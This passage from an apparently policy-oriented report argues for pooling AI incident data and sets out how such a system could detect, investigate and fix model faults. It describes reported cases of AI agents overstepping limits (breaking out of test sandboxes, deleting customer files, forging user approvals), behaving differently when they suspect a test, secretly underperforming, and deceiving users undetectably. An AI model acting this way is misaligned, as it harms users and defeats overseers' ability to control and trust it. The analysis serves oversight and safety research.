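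Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, notes that Meta announced a similar breach by one of its agents, and that an OpenAI employee acknowledged incidents from before the July attack. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of concerning behaviour in mid-September, together with a framework for reporting misalignment. By the end of the month OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios story relayed by Parekh (2026). An episode under examination need not be a breach, or even misconduct. Much of the increase in reported cases came from people searching their records, so the public announcements alone don't show that agents suddenly became uncontrollable in July.

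Some companies also delayed sharing what they knew. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Waiting for complete findings is understandable, but it defeats the purpose of pooling, because other developers can't search their records for a pattern they haven't heard of.

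Outside bodies mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, based its summary of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases on the companies' own reports. OpenAI engaged the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent assessment, but METR said its review would answer a specific set of questions and not establish the root cause.

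### Tests and customer use

Many of these events happened during tests. OpenAI's agents were working on an internal hacking challenge when they broke into Hugging Face, and Gemini and the Claude models in Anthropic's review were also in tests run with outside partners. So was the model that filed 20 incomplete applications on a live US visa site. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agents had permission to use the internet, and the safeguards that normally block hacking had been deliberately turned off. The institute recorded 17 actions it had not authorised, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

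A rate from such tests can't be applied to customers, who usually run models with safeguards on and give them easier tasks. It also isn't always clear what a test's rate means. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may have had no route to the internet. If only 1,000 runs had one, the rate among runs where the failure was possible would be about one in 167.

By contrast, the July file deletions and most of the incidents in the X study happened to people who were simply using a product. For example, a coding agent destroyed a customer's live servers and two and a half years of student submissions. These cases are better evidence of everyday risk, but nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

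The distinction can be unclear, because a test for the developer may be a real attack for someone else. IST rates the summer's three groups of incidents at level 2 on its scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental loss of control), partly because the agents' actions had moved beyond the test environment. A central body should therefore record why the model was running separately from whether its actions reached anyone outside. It needs the first to choose the right exposure figure and the second to judge how urgent the case is.

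### What pooling could add

Pooled records could show that the same failure recurs across deployers. In one case from the X study, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website update, acted on it, and then said the message had come from the user. The August update lists more cases of this type, according to IT之家, including one in which an agent imitated its user's writing style to invent an order to delete a folder of source code. A deployer that saw this once might blame a software glitch, but a central body that received reports of it from 15 deployers using the same model version would have good reason to ask the developer about it.

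A model that invents a user message may be scheming, or it may have done so by accident. Language models learn to continue text, and a conversation normally continues with the user's next message, so the model might write that message by mistake. Pooled data could help distinguish the two explanations. Accidents should produce all kinds of invented user messages, including useless ones. If nearly all of them grant a permission that the agent lacked, an accident becomes less plausible.

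Pooling could also identify what triggers misbehaviour. Suppose 200 deployers run four million agent tasks in a month and find 20 forged approvals. Sixteen of the forgeries came after the agent found that it lacked a permission, which happened in only 400,000 of the tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Forged approvals | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent met a refused permission | 400,000 | 16 | 4.0 |
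| All others | 3,600,000 | 4 | 0.11 |

Forged approvals are 36 times as common after permission is refused. No deployer could find this pattern alone, because each would expect one forgery in ten months. The developer could use the finding to build a test that refuses permission thousands of times. Meanwhile, deployers could require a human to confirm any approval that follows a refusal.

The comparison requires data on the tasks in which nothing went wrong. IST notes that all the incidents it examined had three conditions in common: some safety classifiers were off, nobody monitored the agents in real time, and there was some path to the internet. Each could plausibly have contributed. But most of the incidents came from hacking tests, where developers routinely turn off the safeguards against hacking, so disabled classifiers would probably be common among uneventful runs too. To show that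 disabling them matters, someone would have to count the uneventful runs with and without them.

The same records would allow comparisons between model versions. According to IST, OpenAI said that earlier models had given up at the obstacle its agents got past in July. A developer can compare versions in its own tests, but deployers' records would show whether the difference also appears in ordinary work. They would also show whether models from several developers changed at about the same time, which might point to a shared training method or to a similar level of ability.

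### Conduct outside tests

Records from ordinary use would be especially valuable because models sometimes recognise a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario with other models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often, and also said more often that they were being tested. The replays alone can't show whether these models have become safer or only better at spotting the test.

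Suspecting a test can also make a model's conduct worse. Before it published the malicious package in Anthropic's test, Claude had reasoned that this would be a real attack on the live internet and "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Telling a model that the target is real may not stop it, however. When the institute replayed its own scenario and told the model that it was attacking a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall.

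Pooled data could show whether a model that behaves better in tests also behaves better in use. Suppose an old version oversteps its permissions in 40 of 1,000 test tasks and a new one in 10, a fall of 75%. In customers' tasks, the old version oversteps in 8 of every 100,000. If that rate also falls by about 75% with the new version, the improvement is probably real. If it stays the same, the new version may have learned to recognise the test, or its training may have fixed only the situations in the test. The comparison works best when the test tasks are similar to customers' tasks, and a developer can make them more similar by building its tests from real transcripts, with the customers' permission.

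Real-world incidents don't entirely avoid the problem of test awareness, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that they do because no test is taking place. In several of their own examples, Gemini treated a real user's request as a test in its written reasoning, and in one it planned how to appear objective as a result. A model that often makes this mistake might behave with some customers as it would in a test. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it does not always reflect what determines a model's answer. Where the developer has this reasoning, it would still be worth recording how often a model mentions a test in ordinary use and whether it behaves differently when it does.

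### What outcome data would miss

Outcome data can reveal concealed conduct only if the concealment fails. A model that invents test results can be caught when someone repeats the test. But if a research agent secretly does worse work than it could, the result looks like a hard problem or a mediocre model. There is no obvious damage or complaint to record, and pooling more of these cases would not help unless someone knew how well the model could have done.

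A fall in recorded deception can mean that models deceive users less or that users notice less of it. Suppose one version deceives users 100 times a month and users notice 50 cases. The next version also deceives them 100 times, but so skilfully that they notice only 10. Recorded deception falls by 80%. Developers could cause this by accident if they train models against only the deception that users report. An investigator can check for it by closely examining a random sample of finished tasks, whether or not anyone complained. If these reviews find as much deception as before, the recorded rate fell because the models became harder to catch.

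A model might also behave differently where it expects monitoring. Complete logs from a small group of deployers are an efficient way to measure accidental failures, as the calculations on rare failures showed. They are less reliable for measuring misconduct that the model avoids when it expects monitoring, because the deployers with the best logs would see the least of it. Choosing some deployers at random would help, as would not mentioning the monitoring scheme in the model's instructions.

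Many deployers lack adequate logs. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what models can do. The gap is widest for open-weight models that deployers run on their own machines, because a person who has changed the weights may be running a version that no one else could identify. Public posts have an advantage here because a user can share a screenshot from any model, but a criminal who runs a private copy will not post about it.

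The most serious limit of pooling is that it can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller events with the same cause come first. The statistical tests used in drug safety rely on repeated events. The sequential test for vaccines needs about nine expected events, on average, to detect a doubled risk. That is tolerable when the failure is a deleted folder, but it makes the test useless for an attack on a power grid.

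Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that minor misconduct may warn of serious incidents, and compare it to near misses in aviation. The Hugging Face breach gives this some support. Earlier models had already run into the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox, and OpenAI's agents had discussed the hack with one another in early May, according to IST. If OpenAI had looked for such attempts and treated them as near misses, it might have fixed the weakness before July. It would not have needed anyone else's data to do so, but a report to a central body could have prompted other developers to check their own sandboxes.

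The comparison with aviation is weakest for the kind of scheming that worries researchers most. A faulty altimeter is no less likely to fail when someone is checking it, but a model with a hidden goal and enough foresight might behave well in every ordinary task until it had one good opportunity. Such a model and a safe one would be equally likely to produce a month without incidents, so a clean month would not change the odds between them, and neither would ten years of clean records from every deployer in the world. Evidence against this possibility would have to come from elsewhere, such as research that examines a model's internal workings, and limits on what any model can do without a person's approval could reduce the risk.

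## Who should hold the data and act on a signal

A hospital may see harm from a faulty model that it can't repair, while the developer, who can withdraw the model, may never see that harm. Somebody has to get evidence of harm to those who can act on it, and at least five arrangements could do so.

| Who holds the data | Failures it would catch | Failures it would miss | Conflict of interest | Cost |
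|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, for its own customers | Faults visible in prompts, answers and agents' commands | Harm that appears later, and faults in copies that deployers run themselves | Publishing a failure drives away customers and invites lawsuits | Low, because the developer already has the logs |
| Sector regulators, separately | Failures that experts in one field recognise, such as wrong doses | Faults spread thinly over many sectors, and uses that no regulator covers | A regulator may not want to find fault with a product it approved | Moderate, with duplicate forms for firms |
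| One government body | Faults that cross sectors and developers | Whatever deployers fail to notice or report | It may avoid reports that make it look bad | High, because it needs many analysts |
| An independent non-profit | Failures that people will describe only in confidence | How often failures occur, unless companies supply usage figures | It depends on its funders | Low to moderate, but the money may run out |
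| Each deployer, under common rules | The rate of any failure that somebody has defined | New failures that no query looks for | Deployers calculate their own results | Low at the centre, high for deployers |

### How the five compare

Developers could start soonest. Dai and colleagues note that a developer knows exactly when it changed a model, can gather more data quickly and can correct the fault itself. But it can also ignore what it finds or keep it private. After complaints spread on X, OpenAI quickly withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Around the same time, Reddit posts described people who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not respond as quickly. Dai and colleagues think the main reason is that the second problem was harder to fix. They also suspect that a series of individual stories put less pressure on the company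 than a visible wave of similar complaints.

Many complaints would never reach the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a European poll of consumers who had reported a faulty product. The consumers told the retailer or service provider in 81% of cases, the manufacturer in 26% and a government agency in 10%. The deployer is the nearest equivalent of the retailer for AI, so a scheme that relies on users' reports needs deployers to pass them on.

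Sector regulators are better placed to judge harm. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, the full paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues behind the Stanford HAI brief, proposes sending AI failures in medical devices to the FDA's existing systems and those in aviation to NASA's existing system. Cross-references would alert any other agencies affected by a case. But no sector regulator is responsible for a coding agent that deletes a programmer's files.

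Separate collection also makes a fault harder to detect. Suppose the 200 deployers' four million monthly tasks fall evenly into ten sectors, and each sector's regulator receives every report from its own deployers. Each regulator would expect four deletions a month normally and eight with the faulty version. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% in any month, it would have to set its alarm threshold at nine deletions, and it would then detect the fault in only 41% of months. About four of the ten regulators would raise an alarm in the first month of the fault, whereas all ten together would normally raise about one every five months. That many alarms at once would be hard to dismiss as coincidence if the regulators shared them, but otherwise each might attribute its own to chance.

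A single government body could combine the figures without replacing the regulators. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of environmental damage, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and forwards each to the right agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

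Wei and Heim write that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputation. Companies also tend to cooperate more with agencies that can't punish them, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. This is a reason to keep the analysts separate from the regulator that orders a fix, as aviation does.

The cost depends on what the body collects. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits would probably be far greater. They also describe incident reporting as relatively cheap for governments, because an agency can wait for reports and doesn't need to monitor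 anyone. But an agency that only waits for reports doesn't know the total number of uses, so it can't calculate a failure rate.

Non-profits can often win trust, but many struggle to survive. Dai and colleagues point out that many outside audits are funded by grants and end when the funding runs out. Non-profits also can't compel a company to act. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected reports of recommended YouTube videos that users regretted watching, and YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm in response.

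A university can be a more durable host. After a worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to software flaws, and it still operates. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST create a national database of AI flaws, which NIST could run itself or entrust to universities or research institutions. Reporting would be voluntary, and the bill has no provision for collecting usage figures.

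The fifth arrangement, in which deployers keep their own records and answer common queries, follows the Sentinel model. It protects confidentiality best but is unlikely to arise by itself. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would collect and share their own incident data. He writes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, mainly because companies fear liability and governments find it politically difficult to gather evidence against powerful firms.

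### A working example in hospitals

ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it extended the channel to errors by AI tools, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Its clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

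ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and can't provide an error rate, but the share who were unsure suggests that AI errors can be hard to recognize. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a speaker as saying there is still no standard way to consistently detect when AI contributed to a safety event.

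ECRI's approach suits errors that a clinician can recognise, such as a wrong dose in an AI scribe's note. If several hospitals reported the same error, ECRI could warn other hospitals, including those outside its network. The approach would have been less useful for the cases that Epic's sepsis alarm missed, because nobody had a reason to report them. ECRI also can't order a hospital to hand over usage figures or a manufacturer to fix its product.

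### What the proposals would collect

Most proposals combine compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from everyone else. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, want mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under a common standard. Bommasani and colleagues would require reports from developers, invite them from users, and share them with agencies with expertise in the field. Their proposal starts with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because past schemes with broad criteria have sometimes collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find. Gailmard and colleagues would also start narrowly, limiting the first mandatory reports to severe incidents.

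That limit would exclude many of the failures for which pooling is most useful, such as wiped folders and wrong doses that a nurse corrects. A scheme can instead start small by counting only a few types of failure, at every level of severity.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test their models thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would be a mistake for failures too rare for tests to catch, because the exemption would remove the data needed to find them.

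Dai and colleagues propose collecting the public's reports about one named system at a time. They argue that patterns in the reports must lead to action, and contrast the US vaccine reporting system with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns across the complaints, even though academics have found troubling patterns. If a central body merely forwarded AI complaints to developers, the patterns across them could likewise lead to no action.

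Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object to rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. They would also consider how autonomously a system acts, which tools it can use and where it runs. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain so that it includes open models. They also call for cheaper ways to report and strong standards on conflicts of interest.

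None of these proposals fully solves the problem of exposure. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone provide little information about the size of a risk, but they treat collecting usage data as outside the scope of their paper. Bommasani and colleagues come closer by suggesting that companies hosting models regularly publish figures on how much those models are used. This would also cover open models wherever a cloud company runs them. Wei and Heim take no position on whether incident reporting is worth its cost compared with other policies.

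### The case against a central body

A central body could burden thousands of small firms, let the state see what people ask chatbots, and create a database that attackers would want to steal. It could also overwhelm a small staff with false alarms. If nobody read the reports, the scheme might be worse than none, because companies could say they had told the authorities.

The burden on small deployers is the easiest of these problems to avoid. Suppose the 20 largest deployers run half of the four million monthly tasks. Their complete records would contain about 20 deletions in a normal month and 40 with the faulty version, enough to detect the fault within a month 97% of the time. The other 180 firms would not have to log anything for the central body, but a fault that affected only small firms would be found only through voluntary reports.

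Surveillance is a more serious concern. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a model's training. A monthly count of tasks and failures contains no conversations, but investigators will sometimes need a few transcripts. A government that can demand transcripts to study deleted files may later want them for other purposes. The law would have to forbid such use and let deployers challenge any request that goes beyond the failure under investigation.

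Keeping records with deployers also limits what a single leak could expose, but a leak from the central body could still reveal weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed.

False alarms are mainly a staffing problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 failure types, a loose screen produced about 48 alarms a month, of which ten were real. If each took 40 hours to investigate, the body would need 12 full-time investigators. If it first retested each alarm on the next month's data, about 12 would remain, and three investigators could handle them. These figures assume complete data.

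Even a small team needs money and technical skill. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed), which was $10 million, with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Stanford HAI replies that governments can build a reporting system gradually and with partners. There is some precedent in RADAR, a group of academics founded in 1998, which investigated drug reactions and identified some faster than the FDA did alone. But partners can't replace a permanent staff, and a legislature unwilling to pay for one should not impose the reporting duty.

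### From a signal to a fix

Suppose the deletions double from 40 to 80 in a month. Getting from that signal to a solution takes at least six steps, and only some of them are steps that anyone has the power to require.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can order it today |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Analysts remove duplicates and check whether heavier use or better reporting explains the rise | It needs no order, but nobody has a duty to do it across deployers |
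| Request for logs | Deployers and the developer supply records of the affected tasks | The EU's AI Office can demand information from the developer, and sector regulators from firms they supervise; in the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records in an investigation |
| Replay | Investigators repeat the tasks on the exact model version | The AI Office can demand access to evaluate a model, but no general rule makes developers keep old versions available |
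| Warning | Every deployer learns which version and settings are risky | US regulators can require makers of medical devices and cars to notify customers; for an ordinary fault in a general-purpose model, nobody has a clear power |
| Fix or withdrawal | The developer corrects the model or restores an earlier version | The AI Office can act if a developer breaks the AI Act or a model poses a systemic risk; no US agency has a general power over ordinary faults |
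| Check | Analysts measure the failure rate again | Nobody has a general power to order it for a general-purpose model |

Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA, the FTC and the road safety agency NHTSA already have recall or enforcement powers that can apply to AI. These powers work best when the model is part of a regulated product. For example, the FDA can have a medical device recalled if its AI feature gives wrong doses, but it may have no authority over a general-purpose chatbot in which the same model makes the same mistake.

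In Europe too, the developer might have no duty to report the deleted folders. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that "property" in the Act's definition of a serious incident appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, the loss of a company's files would not count as harm to property.

A warning can help before anyone has the power to order a fix, because deployers could protect themselves by turning off full access, restoring a backup system or switching models. CISA has warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their software, and Gailmard and colleagues report that over three million weaknesses were fixed as a result. CISA can find many vulnerable systems by scanning the internet, but nobody can scan for firms that use a particular model. The developer or host would have to forward the warning to its customers, and for open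 models there may be no customer list.

A model may still be at fault even if nothing goes wrong in a replay. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Investigators should therefore treat a fall in real failures after a fix as better evidence than a clean replay.

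Measuring that fall requires the same data as finding the fault. With complete records, the count should drop from about 80 to 40 in the first full month, which is easy to see. If deployers report only 5% of deletions, the expected number of reports falls from four to two. But even if the fix did nothing, the body would receive two or fewer reports in about a quarter of months. Reports may also drop because users think the problem is over. Analysts should also check other types of failure, since an update can replace old errors with new ones, as happened with Amazon's text system.

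### A minimal design

The design below combines the common format from Dixon and Frase, the tiers of reporting from the California and Stanford proposals, public reports about named systems from Dai and colleagues, and coverage of the whole supply chain from Matias and Zhang. None of these proposals contains the whole design.

Large deployers and those with high-risk uses would fill in a short record each month for every model version and type of task:

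| Field | What the deployer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and settings | GPT-5.6 Sol, July release, high effort |
| Task type | An entry from a short common list | Coding with full file access |
| Exposure | The number of such tasks | 20,000 |
| Outcome | The number of tasks with each listed failure, and with none | Unrequested deletion in 2; no listed failure in 19,998 |
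| Severity | The harm done in each failed task | One folder restored, one lost |

The list might start with 20 types of failure. Prompts, files and conversations would stay with the deployer unless investigators needed them for a specific case. Developers and hosts would separately report how many tasks each version had run, so analysts could spot deployers whose figures looked implausible.

Everyone else, including employees, patients and people who had never used the model, could send a report at any time through a simple form. These reports would reveal failures missing from the list. If several users described an agent that forged their approval, the body could add "forged approval" to the list and get a first count from the large deployers a month or two later.

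Whether a deployment counts as high-risk should depend on what the system can do and where it is used, as Matias and Zhang propose. A small clinic whose agent can change prescriptions would qualify, while a large retailer that uses a model to draft product descriptions might not. The deployer of an open model could identify it by a digital fingerprint of its weights, which would be the same for every identical copy. Altered weights would have a different fingerprint, so a deployer who had changed them would also have to name the original model.

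Software can count deleted folders automatically, but it can't reliably tell whether a medical note is correct. For failures that software can't reliably detect, deployers would have people check a random sample of tasks and would report the sample size as the exposure. Even this design relies on deployers cooperating. Ansari finds that many of the technical tools for monitoring AI in use already exist commercially, but that none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

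The central body would analyse the records and publish failure rates by version, but it would have no power to fine anyone. It would pass confirmed faults to whichever regulator could act, and publish those for which it found no such regulator. Gailmard and colleagues suggest expiry dates for reporting rules, which would make sense here. Lawmakers could let the scheme lapse after several years unless it had found faults that developers and deployers had missed or found only later.
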